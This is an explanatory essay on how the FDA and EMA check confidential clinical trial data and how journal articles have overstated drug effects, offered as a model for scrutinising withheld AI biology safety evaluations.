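# Drug Regulators' Review of Confidential Trial Data as a Model for Withheld AI Biology Evaluations

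## What drug regulators see and the public does not

The companies that build the most capable AI models, and some governments, test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. They ask the models expert questions about laboratory work, have specialists probe them for dangerous advice, and run uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. They publish only part of the results because a full account might reveal the step at which a model helped or give away the test questions, and because some of the material is a trade secret.

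Withheld AI biology evaluations miss the error-checking that comes with publication. When scientists publish a study with its methods and data, outsiders can redo the arithmetic, question the design and repeat the work. Outsiders can't do this for a withheld finding, so a badly chosen comparison group or a miscounted result can go unnoticed while people rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to release. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades. Drug regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), judge medicines on trial data that the public never sees in full, and do much of the checking themselves, in private. The review of one drug shows what this checking involves.

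### From the first trial to the application

A drug's sponsor, the company or institution that runs its trials and applies for approval, carries the burden of proving that the drug is safe and effective. In the United States, these requirements followed two disasters, according to a history of the FDA by the AI Now Institute, a research group on AI policy. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous sulfanilamide elixir killed more than a hundred people. It added proof of efficacy in 1962, after thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that the FDA had refused to approve, caused severe birth defects in other countries.

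Drug testing in people proceeds in phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what doses they tolerate. In Phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it has a useful effect and at what dose. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Regulators usually base approval on these larger trials.

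A trial's records start with the patients' hospital charts and laboratory results. Staff at each trial site copy the relevant entries onto case report forms. The sponsor merges the forms into datasets of each patient's visits and measurements, called individual patient data. Its statisticians calculate results from the datasets, and its writers describe the trial in a clinical study report, often thousands of pages long. The report includes the protocol and every change to it, the statistical plan, the reasons patients dropped out, the tables of results and a narrative of each death. If a journal article appears, it is perhaps ten pages long. Each step loses detail and involves choices that readers of the later documents cannot see.

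The application contains all this for every trial, along with the animal studies and a description of how to manufacture the drug. The think tank IFP, which campaigns for wider access to these files, puts a typical one at 10,000 to 20,000 pages. *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents* (Amarilyo, Furst and colleagues, 2016) lists the contents of the clinical part of a US application: the raw dataset, the sponsor's statistical analyses, and copies of the case report forms for patients who died, left the trial or had a serious adverse event.

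### Reading a trial result

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so the groups differ at the outset only by chance. The primary outcome is the measurement, chosen before the trial starts, that determines whether the trial succeeds. In most trials of rheumatoid arthritis drugs it is a score called ACR20, which counts a patient as a responder if the numbers of tender and swollen joints both fall by at least 20% and at least three of five other measures, such as pain, improve by as much. Choosing the outcome in advance matters because a sponsor who can pick it afterwards has many chances to find a favourable result by luck. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual statistical test.

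In an invented trial, a sponsor randomises 400 patients, half to a drug and half to a placebo. Thirty patients on the drug and ten on the placebo leave before the final assessment. The sponsor counts only the patients it assessed, and finds that 90 of 170 responded on the drug (53%) and 80 of 190 on the placebo (42%), a gap of 11 percentage points. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the drug did nothing, is 0.04, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repeated trials, runs from about 1 point to 21, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or almost none.

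Suppose a reviewer asks why three times as many people left the drug group. If they left because the treatment made them ill or didn't help them, leaving them out of the analysis makes the drug look better than it is. Counting every dropout as a failure gives success rates of 45% (90 of 200) against 40% (80 of 200). The gap shrinks to 5 points, the p-value rises to 0.31 and the confidence interval runs from about minus 5 to plus 15 points. The trial no longer shows that the drug works, though nobody has falsified anything. A reader who knew the dropout counts could do this calculation, but finding out why each of the thirty left, when they left and how they were doing at the time takes the individual patient data.

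### What the FDA does with the data

FDA reviewers do this kind of work routinely. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and toxicologists each write their own evaluation of the application. When they recalculate the sponsor's results from its data, which is called reanalysis, they need not follow the sponsor's choices. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page of an FDA handbook archived in 2009, describes some typical cases. A medical reviewer may want to know how the drug did in a group of patients that the sponsor never analysed separately, or may disagree with the sponsor about which patients belong in the analysis and test the claim again on a different set. If the reviewer's numbers differ from the sponsor's, the reviewer will probably ask the statistician for a reanalysis as well.

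Amarilyo and colleagues compared the FDA's figures with the journal articles for 33 trials of eight arthritis drugs, which gives some idea of how much such choices change the results. The estimated benefit differed in 24 of 61 comparisons of a drug with its control, and 11 of those differences were statistically significant. In nine of the 24, one source counted every randomised patient and the other counted a narrower group, such as those who received treatment. In six, the two sources included different patients, sometimes because the FDA had excluded data from disbarred trial sites. Rounding explained another six, and the last three were unexplained.

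The FDA's figure was more favourable to the drug than the journal article's in 15 of the 24 cases. For certolizumab, the article counted patients without a final assessment as failures, while the FDA left them out. When the FDA repeated its analysis using the article's method, the results were similar. A regulator's reanalysis therefore does not always produce a less favourable result, and Amarilyo and colleagues note that the FDA did not consistently prefer either way of counting.

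Counts of harm were harder to reconcile. In one trial of the drug anakinra, the FDA counted 81 patients across all groups who withdrew because of adverse events, while the journal article reported 33. The researchers could not find out why. None of the discrepancies in the study changed a trial's main conclusion, which is reassuring about these eight drugs. But the study covers a single disease and two measures, and it compares FDA reviews with journal articles, so it can't show how often reviewers overturned what the sponsor had put in its application.

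Reanalysis can miss data that were already false when they entered the dataset, so the FDA also sends inspectors to a sample of the trial sites, often those that enrolled many patients or had odd results. An inspector compares the case report forms with the hospital charts, checks that the patients existed, consented and met the entry criteria, and reviews the site's records of the drug it handed out. If the inspector finds serious breaches, the agency can drop the site's patients from its analysis, as it did in the arthritis trials.

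When an application raises a hard question, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The members read briefing documents from the agency and the sponsor, hear from both at a mostly public meeting, and vote, though the FDA does not have to follow the vote. They receive summaries and tables rather than the datasets, but they can still learn things that journal readers can't. For example, the briefing package for the FDA's arthritis committee included a 12-week trial of anakinra that never appeared in a journal. The trial found no difference between low doses and placebo, which supported the case for using a higher dose.

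The agency then approves the drug or sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why it cannot approve the application as it stands. The two sides often disagree about what the trial measured. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported on a review of 22 applications that the FDA had at first rejected over efficacy. In eight of them, the agency and the sponsor disagreed about the primary outcome. Some sponsors had used a surrogate, a stand-in for how patients feel or how long they live, that was not on the FDA's list of surrogates. Others had used an accepted outcome but shown an effect that might mean little to patients. Fifteen of the 22 sponsors submitted more material, such as new trials, corrected data or new subgroup analyses, and seven submitted nothing new.

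### How Europe differs

EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission then grants or refuses authorisation. Teams from national agencies, led by committee members called rapporteurs, do the assessment. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, sponsors have traditionally sent either summaries or individual patient data as listings in PDF files. An assessor can read in such a listing that a patient dropped out on day 40, but cannot sort the data, total them or run a statistical model on them.

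When European assessors want a different analysis, they normally ask the sponsor to run it. Even if they choose the right analysis, the party with the most to lose does the calculation. EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025) cites Article 7(c) of Regulation 726/2004, under which the committee can ask a sponsor for additional information, including datasets, but EMA has not done so routinely. Some years ago the agency announced a plan to require analysable data with every application within a few years. Pink Sheet's *Sea change at EMA* attributed the change to long-standing concerns about how robust the companies' own analyses were.

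EMA instead began a voluntary pilot in September 2022. Sponsors submit electronic datasets, and the rapporteurs' teams, EMA staff or a contractor at the Danish Medicines Agency analyse them. Sponsors have no say in the analysis beforehand, but they receive the method and results and can respond. The pilot has grown slowly, from five applications by the end of 2023 to ten by June 2025 (Psarelli, *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, 2025) and thirteen by December 2025 (EMA, *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report*, 2026). By comparison, the committee gives an opinion on roughly a hundred new medicines a year.

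EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, the interim report on the first five applications, includes a survey of participants. Of those who responded, 83% thought using clinical study data added value to the assessment, and 93% thought it added value in choosing which sites to inspect. They considered it most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were in dispute. They also said the national agencies were short of statistical programmers and biostatisticians, so a legal right to the data would not be enough.

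I would not use this survey as evidence that access to the data catches errors. It collected opinions from people who had agreed to take part, and a sponsor with a weak dataset had no reason to volunteer.

The pilot will soon become a requirement. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), Stefanie Prilla of EMA told a joint meeting of Europe's medicines agencies in April 2026 that the EU's new pharmaceutical law will require electronic trial data with most first applications to EMA and leave regulators free to decide what to analyse. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Its main regulation applies 24 months later, at the end of 2028, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's guide *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026).

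### Why the data stay secret

Regulators treat most of an application as commercially confidential information, meaning material whose release would harm the owner's business. In the United States, the strongest protection is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law under which a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to request federal records, has a matching exception, Exemption 4, for trade secrets and for confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Another exemption protects medical files. An exemption only permits an agency to withhold a record, but courts read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. In practice, the FDA therefore may not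 release that information unless another law authorises it.

FDA rules at 21 CFR 20.61 define a trade secret as a commercially valuable formula, process or device used in making a product, and confidential commercial information as valuable business data that its owner customarily keeps private. Before releasing anything that might qualify, the agency must give the company a chance to object. Under 21 CFR 314.430, which covers drug applications, the FDA will not confirm before approval that an application exists unless the sponsor has made it public, and it releases only the data that a public discussion, such as an advisory committee meeting, may need. After approval it releases a summary of the safety and effectiveness data, and since 2007 Congress has also required it to publish the analysis behind its approvals. The FDA releases the full safety and effectiveness data on request only in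 special cases, such as when the sponsor has abandoned the drug, and the sponsor can still object by citing extraordinary circumstances. The agency keeps manufacturing methods secret both before and after approval.

IFP describes a case in which researchers wanted the safety data on Ro 24-7429, an HIV drug that Hoffmann-La Roche had dropped more than 20 years earlier, because they hoped to try it in leukaemia. The FDA released 464 pages, including trial protocols and adverse event data, but blacked out everything about manufacturing.

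The courts have made withholding easier. From 1974 an agency that relied on Exemption 4 had to show that disclosure would do the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. An agency can now withhold information if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government expecting it to stay private. A 2016 law allows agencies to withhold records only where they could foresee harm from release, but in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) an appeals court took this to include harm to the submitting company's commercial interests, and upheld the FDA's refusal to release parts of a drug's file. Under Exemption 4 a judge does not weigh what doctors or patients might gain from seeing the data.

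There are good reasons to keep some of this data confidential. A competitor could use a sponsor's file to copy a process or save itself years of work, and companies may tell a regulator less if they expect rivals to read it. Even IFP, which wants far more disclosure, accepts that releasing complete files on drugs still in development would weaken the incentive to develop them. These reasons are much weaker for a drug that nobody has worked on in 20 years.

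In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that clinical study reports are confidential as a class, and EMA publishes many of them, with redactions, under its own policy. The Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), in its February 2026 text, still requires EMA to delete anything commercially confidential from the summary it publishes of its assessment of each drug. The FDA rarely releases a full trial report, but it holds the patient-level data, which EMA has mostly not held in usable form.

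| Who | What they see | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Everything about its own drug; in a blinded trial, results by treatment group only after the trial ends | Other companies' applications |
| Data monitoring committee (independent experts who watch a running trial) | Results by treatment group while the trial is still running | Manufacturing data and, often, the sponsor's other trials |
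| FDA reviewer | The whole application, with individual patient data; inspection findings; other companies' applications | Whatever the sponsor left out |
| EMA assessor | Summaries, clinical study reports, patient listings in PDF; datasets in the pilot or on request | Most datasets in a form they can analyse, until the new law applies |
| Advisory committee | Briefing documents and presentations from the FDA and the sponsor | Datasets and most full clinical study reports |
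| Journal reader | The article and its supplements | The clinical study report, usually the datasets, and any trial that nobody published |
| Public | The drug's label, redacted FDA review memos, the trial reports that EMA releases | Individual patient data, manufacturing methods, nearly all of a pending application |

Journal peer reviewers, like readers, usually see the manuscript but not the data behind it. Doctors therefore get most of their knowledge of a drug from articles that nobody outside the sponsor and the investigators has checked against patient records, even when a regulator has checked the same trial. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) reports a remedy proposed by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, in which regulators would publish their own reviews of the primary data on academic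 platforms, next to the investigators' results.

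## Comparing regulators' files with published articles

If regulators' private checking is useful, their files should describe a drug more accurately than journals do. Researchers have tested this by listing every trial in the FDA's reviews of a drug, looking for the journal article on each one and comparing the results. The differences measure reporting bias, the distortion that arises when a study's results affect whether or how its authors publish it.

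The method works because the FDA usually learns of trials before their results are known. A sponsor must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application, with a protocol that fixes how it will collect and analyse the data, and must later report the results, even disappointing ones, using those methods. Without a list of registered trials, researchers have to guess at missing trials from patterns in the published ones, such as small trials with suspiciously large effects, and these patterns can't prove that any trial is missing.

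*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known comparison of this kind. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had been a medical reviewer at the FDA. The team matched 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004 to published articles, using the drug, dose, number of patients, duration and lead investigator. When they found no article, they contacted the sponsor, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. Few articles named a primary outcome, so the team used the first drug-placebo comparison in each article, which is roughly the result a busy doctor would remember.

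To combine trials that scored depression on different scales, they converted each result into an effect size. This is the difference between the drug and placebo groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, though Jacob Cohen, who proposed these benchmarks, admitted that he based them on intuition.

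### How missing trials inflate an effect

Suppose a sponsor runs six trials of one drug, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo. With groups of this size, an effect has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

| Trial | Effect in the regulator's file | p-value | Effect in the journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
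| D | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.30, on a different outcome |
| E | 0.06 | 0.67 | No article |
| F | −0.02 | 0.89 | No article |
| Average | 0.20 | | 0.33 |

Trials A, B and C succeed, and the sponsor publishes them as they are. Trial D fails on its primary outcome, so its article leads with another outcome on which the drug did better. Nobody writes up E and F. Every number in the four articles is correct, but a reader who pools them gets 0.33, while the six trials together give 0.20. Most of the difference comes from leaving out E and F, because the other four average 0.29 on their planned outcomes, and the rest comes from the switch in trial D.

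The error also affects later research. A scientist who trusts the 0.33 and wants an 80% chance of a significant result will recruit about 145 patients per group. If the true effect is 0.20, that trial has only a 40% chance of a significant result, and an 80% chance would require about 390 patients per group.

### Antidepressants before and after 2008

The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 antidepressant trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as successes, and only three were published as negative or questionable. Nine of the 11 articles that reported success left out the failed primary outcome. The journals therefore showed 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA's files showed 38 in 74 (51%).

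The pooled effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on an antidepressant did better than 62% of placebo patients by the FDA's figure and 66% by the journals'. The articles overstated the effects of all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. When Turner and colleagues used the FDA's figures for the published trials alone, they got 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the gap came from leaving out the unpublished trials, and the other 0.04 came from how the published trials were reported.

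The count of unpublished trials is probably a little high, because the team ignored articles that covered several trials at once. Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled all of that drug's trials, so the published articles exaggerated a real effect.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated this comparison for four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) were published in agreement with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs.

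Five of the eight misreported or missing trials concerned one drug, vilazodone. Its sponsor had run seven trials. The two that succeeded were published in journals and the five that failed were not, so a doctor who searched the literature would have found only the two successes. Vilazodone's effect size was 0.28 in the articles and 0.16 in the FDA's data.

Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine appeared only in a combined article. The article did not use the planned method of handling dropouts, and the method it used made the pooled result significant. The disappointing results of the separate trials were on the fifth page of the results section. When the 2022 team pooled the two trials by the planned method, they got an effect of 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the results in journal articles matched the FDA's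 on every trial.

Across the four drugs, the effect was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. This inflation of 0.05 is half the 0.10 found for the older drugs, but as a share of the effect in the FDA's files it fell by less, from 32% to 21%. When Turner and colleagues kept only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both sources gave 0.33. This match is weak evidence that the bias has gone, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so keeping only those doses removes many of the failures that a biased literature would hide.

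The firmer finding is that a larger share of failed trials reached journals, though it rests on four drugs. The team thought compulsory public registration of trials had played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought about much of the improvement without it.

### Other drugs

*Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* (Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, 2008) covers new drugs of every kind, not just antidepressants, that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002 and that were still on the market. The 33 applications it examined included 164 efficacy trials. About five years after approval, journals had published or accepted 128 of these trials (78%). Trials that favoured the drug on their primary outcomes had nearly five times the odds of publication, but the size of this advantage is very uncertain (confidence interval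 1.3 to 17).

The published articles also presented the drugs more favourably than the FDA's reviews did. The reviews contained 43 primary outcomes that did not favour the drug, and the articles omitted 20 of them. The researchers could compare the FDA's conclusion with the article's for 99 trials. The two differed in nine trials, and in all nine the article's conclusion was more favourable to the drug.

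Rising and colleagues could not tell why the articles differed from the FDA's files. The FDA might have criticised a sponsor's outcome or analysis, and the article might then have used a better one. Chan (2008) replied in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on the study, that authors should explain such changes, and that corrections made in response to criticism would not favour the drug so often. The reply is convincing, because a sceptical regulator's criticism ought to make the drug look worse at least some of the time.

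Reporting bias was smaller for antipsychotics than for antidepressants. In *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012) compared the FDA's data on 24 trials of eight drugs with journal articles and found that four trials had never been published. The pooled effect size was 0.44 in the FDA's data and 0.48 in the journals, a difference of 8% that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that antipsychotics work better than antidepressants, so fewer trials fail and sponsors have fewer unfavorable results to withhold. Antipsychotics needed about three trials per drug to win approval, compared with about six for antidepressants.

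Bias distorts comparisons between treatments when it inflates some results more than others. In journal articles, antipsychotics had an effect 16% larger than antidepressants had. In the FDA's data the effect was 42% larger, because the journal articles had overstated the effect of antidepressants more.

A small average gap can also hide facts that matter to a prescriber. In one unpublished trial, ziprasidone beat placebo but did worse than haloperidol, a much older drug, on four of five rating scales. This was part of why the FDA refused to approve ziprasidone in 1998, since the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm and had shown no advantage to make up for that risk. The FDA later approved it on the advice of an advisory committee. The articles on iloperidone likewise left out the FDA's finding that it often did worse than established drugs in the same trials. Neither omission affects a pooled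 comparison with placebo, but a doctor choosing between antipsychotics would want to know about both results.

In other fields, the match between regulators' files and published articles ranges from good to poor. For the arthritis drugs, Amarilyo and colleagues found only one unpublished trial in 34 and no consistent bias in the sponsor's favour. Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ, summarised a comparison for heart devices in the journal's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015). The researchers could find articles for only about half of the trials behind 106 devices, and the primary results in those articles matched the FDA's less than half the time.

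### What the comparison cannot settle

These studies show that the regulator held trials and analyses that the public lacked, and that for several kinds of drug, its picture of their effects was less favorable and more accurate. But because the studies use the FDA's reading as the standard, they count every disagreement against the journal and would not reveal a mistake by the FDA.

These comparisons also cannot show that the FDA had all the trial data. As Turner and colleagues pointed out in the antipsychotic study, a sponsor that tests a drug abroad before approaching the FDA has not had to register those trials with the agency, which may never learn of some of them. Chan added that sponsors write their submissions after seeing the data, so the submissions may be slanted too. The published reviews also leave out most trials run after approval, and the comparisons looked mainly at the benefits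 of approved drugs.

The FDA normally wants two positive trials, and vilazodone qualified with two out of seven. People who knew every result in the file could still disagree about whether a drug with an effect size of 0.16 should be on the market.

The FDA's handling of iloperidone is harder to defend. The sponsor's first three trials enrolled patients with schizophrenia or a related illness, schizoaffective disorder. The FDA judged one of them positive and asked for another trial, in schizophrenia alone. That trial succeeded, but in July 2008 the agency refused the drug because it still lacked two positive trials in schizophrenia. After the sponsor appealed, the FDA reanalysed the first three trials, counting only the patients with schizophrenia. The trial it had originally judged positive now failed (p = 0.31), but one of the other two was now positive, which gave the drug its second positive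 trial. The FDA approved iloperidone in May 2009.

The agency had a medical reason for separating the two illnesses and had asked for schizophrenia-only data years earlier. But it ran the decisive analysis after the results were in, a practice that prespecified analysis plans are meant to prevent.

### Why doctors did not see the fuller picture

The FDA approved fluoxetine, sold as Prozac, in December 1987. In January 2008, a comparison of the agency's files with published articles revealed how many antidepressant trials had failed. For most of the two decades in between, the FDA had records of the failed trials, while doctors relied on journal articles when prescribing.

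The files were hard to obtain and use. For eight of the 12 older antidepressants, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through Freedom of Information requests. A 1996 law on electronic access to government records did not cover reviews of drugs approved earlier, such as the antipsychotic risperidone. The FDA posted newer reviews on its website as unsearchable scans, so Turner's team had to run text-recognition software on the antipsychotic files. Rising and colleagues found the documents often incomplete, with no clear list of the trials the FDA had relied on. Amarilyo and colleagues could not get the reviews of rituximab in arthritis, even after asking the agency.

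The people who could have written the articles often did not. Rising's team found no case in which a sponsor had forbidden publication, but some investigators said they had wanted to publish and never managed to. One said the company and the lead investigator never had time for it at the same moment. Journals may be less to blame than their reputation suggests. The team cited a study of 1,107 manuscripts at three major medical journals, in which significant results did not improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

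The FDA used its reviews to decide whether to approve drugs and did not set out to correct the literature. In 2016, Amarilyo and colleagues were still suggesting that it could notify a trial's authors when their figures differed from its own.

### Rejected drugs

Outsiders knew even less about drugs that the FDA turned down. The agency published reviews only of drugs it had approved and kept its complete response letters confidential, so the sponsor's press release was usually the only public account of a rejection. Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues had the letters and could check those accounts against them. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), they split 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements about what was wrong and looked for each one in the sponsor's press release.

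The sponsors' press releases included 93 of the 687 statements in the FDA's letters (14%). They covered 30 of 191 statements about efficacy and 22 of 150 about safety, leaving out 85% of the FDA's concerns in these two areas. For 11 letters the sponsor issued no press release, and another 13 press releases included none of the letter's statements. Sponsors disclosed demands for a new trial more often, in 19 of 32 cases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

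Sponsors disclosed even less when the FDA declined to begin reviewing an application because it was too deficient. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), another study by FDA staff, found that applicants had announced 16 of 103 such letters and disclosed 5% of the reasons in them.

Two lawyers, Karst and Torrente (2015), objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that Lurie's team had counted every statement alike, without saying how many of the concerns were material to the FDA's decision. This weakens the 14% figure, since a fair summary of a rejection could skip dozens of minor faults, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the deaths. Karst and Torrente also noted that the FDA had an interest in the result because it had wanted for years to publish the letters. Nobody outside the agency could check its count while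 the letters were secret. Outsiders can start to do so now that the FDA has begun releasing letters, but an expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026) had not yet seen a formal analysis of whether companies have become more candid.

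## Outside researchers re-reading released trial reports

The FDA's published reviews include its staff's conclusions about each trial. Outsiders need the sponsor's clinical study report to check those conclusions or investigate a question the staff skipped. The EMA has published these reports since 2016 under its Policy 0070. For older drugs, researchers have usually had to fight for the reports one drug at a time.

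### How Policy 0070 works

The policy applies to medicines that go through EMA's single EU-wide approval procedure. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency publishes the sponsor's overview and summary of the clinical evidence, the report on each trial, and three appendices to that report: the protocol, the blank form for recording a patient's data, and the statistical methods. It publishes these even if it rejects the drug or the sponsor withdraws the application. It does not publish the manufacturing part of the file, individual reports of side effects from patients taking the marketed drug, or trials that independent investigators ran and never submitted.

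In the EMA timetable presented in Quigley's *Clinical data publication* (2024), the agency writes to the sponsor on day 121 of the assessment, before the committee gives its opinion on the drug, and lists the documents it expects. The sponsor marks every passage it wants to remove and must submit the marked copies within 30 days of the opinion. EMA then has up to 84 days to review the proposed redactions. Covington's *EMA publishes proactive disclosure guidance* (2016) summarises the original guidance, which gave the sponsor seven days to accept EMA's conclusions in writing before it submitted a final redacted version. EMA aims to publish within 120 days of the opinion.

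Sponsors can black out commercially confidential information, but EMA generally does not consider clinical data confidential. The sponsor has to explain how releasing each passage would damage its economic interests. EMA rejects a redaction if the information is already public or the explanation is inadequate. It has allowed companies to redact details of manufacturing and laboratory tests, as well as candidate products they dropped.

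Few commercial redactions remain in the documents EMA publishes. Sponsors proposed them in seven of the 46 sets of COVID-19 documents published in 2022, and EMA accepted some in three (Quigley, 2023, *Policy 0070 relaunch*). Of the 206,771 published pages, 21 had any commercial redaction, or about one in 10,000.

Sponsors can also remove details that might identify patients. If a report described a 71-year-old woman in a small country who had a stroke on a particular date, a neighbour could recognise her. The sponsor can black out such details or make them less precise, for example by giving an age range. EMA's *External guidance* of 2018 suggested a maximum 0.09 probability of identifying anyone, which roughly means that each patient must look the same as at least ten others on the details a stranger might know. Sponsors can calculate this probability or judge it as high, medium or low.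 They must also publish a report on their method and how much it reduced the usefulness of the data. In 2025 EMA revised the guidance to encourage methods that keep more of the data usable, according to its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025). The revision also lets sponsors temporarily hide interim results from trials that are still blinded.

Readers need an EMA account and can either view documents on screen or register to download and print them. The terms of use forbid readers from trying to identify patients or using the documents in their own drug applications.

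### Publication and access on request

Policy 0070 is separate from the older right to request documents from EU institutions under Regulation 1049/2001. Under that regulation, anyone can ask EMA for a document it holds, including trial reports from before the policy began, but they have to know what to ask for and then wait. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) lists 732 requests in 2025, including 336 from drug companies and 137 from academics. EMA refused only 14 of the 475 requests it closed, but had not started on another 421.

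EMA adopted Policy 0070 on 2 October 2014, according to Allen & Overy's *EMA issues revised guidance on the publication of clinical data*. The policy applied to new applications from January 2015, and EMA published the first reports in October 2016. The website covered 50 medicines in its first year. EMA suspended publication in December 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2020 only for COVID-19 medicines. It then restarted publication for new active substances that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards.

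In April 2025 EMA widened the policy to cover other new applications, new uses and new forms of existing drugs. It still leaves out generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs), partly because their applications contain few clinical data. *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (Castle, Blaney and Dirkzwager, 2024) also attributes the exclusion to how few people had read the ones EMA published. EMA also dropped its plan to work through the backlog and will publish older files only on request, so a reader who wants the reports on a drug approved during the suspension may have to request them and wait.

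In 2025 EMA published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, or about 2.4 million pages. That was nearly 12 times as many pages as it released on request.

The released material doesn't include datasets. Wathion (2015), in *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy*, told companies that the first phase of the policy covered reports only and that EMA would publish individual patient data "at a later stage". More than ten years later, EMA has not published that data. An outsider can check a report's conclusions against its protocol and tables, but usually can't recalculate the results from patients' records.

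### The court cases

EMA could not have published on this scale if the courts had let companies treat whole trial reports as secret. In 2013 AbbVie and InterMune sued to stop the agency from releasing their documents on request. They won temporary orders, but the EU's Court of Justice set these aside. In February 2018 the General Court, which hears such cases first, ruled for EMA against three more companies, as Sheridan reported in *EU Court of Justice backs EMA stance on data transparency* (2018).

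Two of the three companies appealed. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a clinical study report on Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and Merck's animal health arm wanted to withhold toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Both argued that such documents should be presumed confidential in full. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, sided with the companies, but the court rejected their argument in January 2020, according to Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*.

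The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) states that, before EMA decides, an objector must identify specific passages and explain how releasing them would foreseeably harm its commercial interests. A general fear that competitors might misuse the data is not enough. The court also said that EMA may presume a class of documents confidential but does not have to, so the current openness depends partly on EMA's own choice.

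### Oseltamivir

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, in case of a flu pandemic. They hoped it would shorten the illness, prevent complications such as pneumonia, and keep people out of hospital. A 2006 review by Cochrane, a network of researchers that assesses medical evidence, had supported the claim that the drug prevented complications. That review relied on an analysis of ten trials sponsored by the manufacturer, Roche, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

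When the Cochrane team tried to check that analysis in 2009, Roche first declined to supply the data, then sent a selection of files, according to a 2010 review, *Reporting bias in medical research*. The team withdrew its support for the earlier finding, saying it might be unreliable. After The BMJ and Channel 4 News publicised the dispute, Roche promised access to the full reports. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes how the team still had not received them from the company more than two years later. The team got parts of the reports from EMA by request, and Roche released the rest in 2013.

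*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) then reviewed clinical study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. The team found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but found no significant effect on hospital admissions. Oseltamivir also caused nausea and vomiting.

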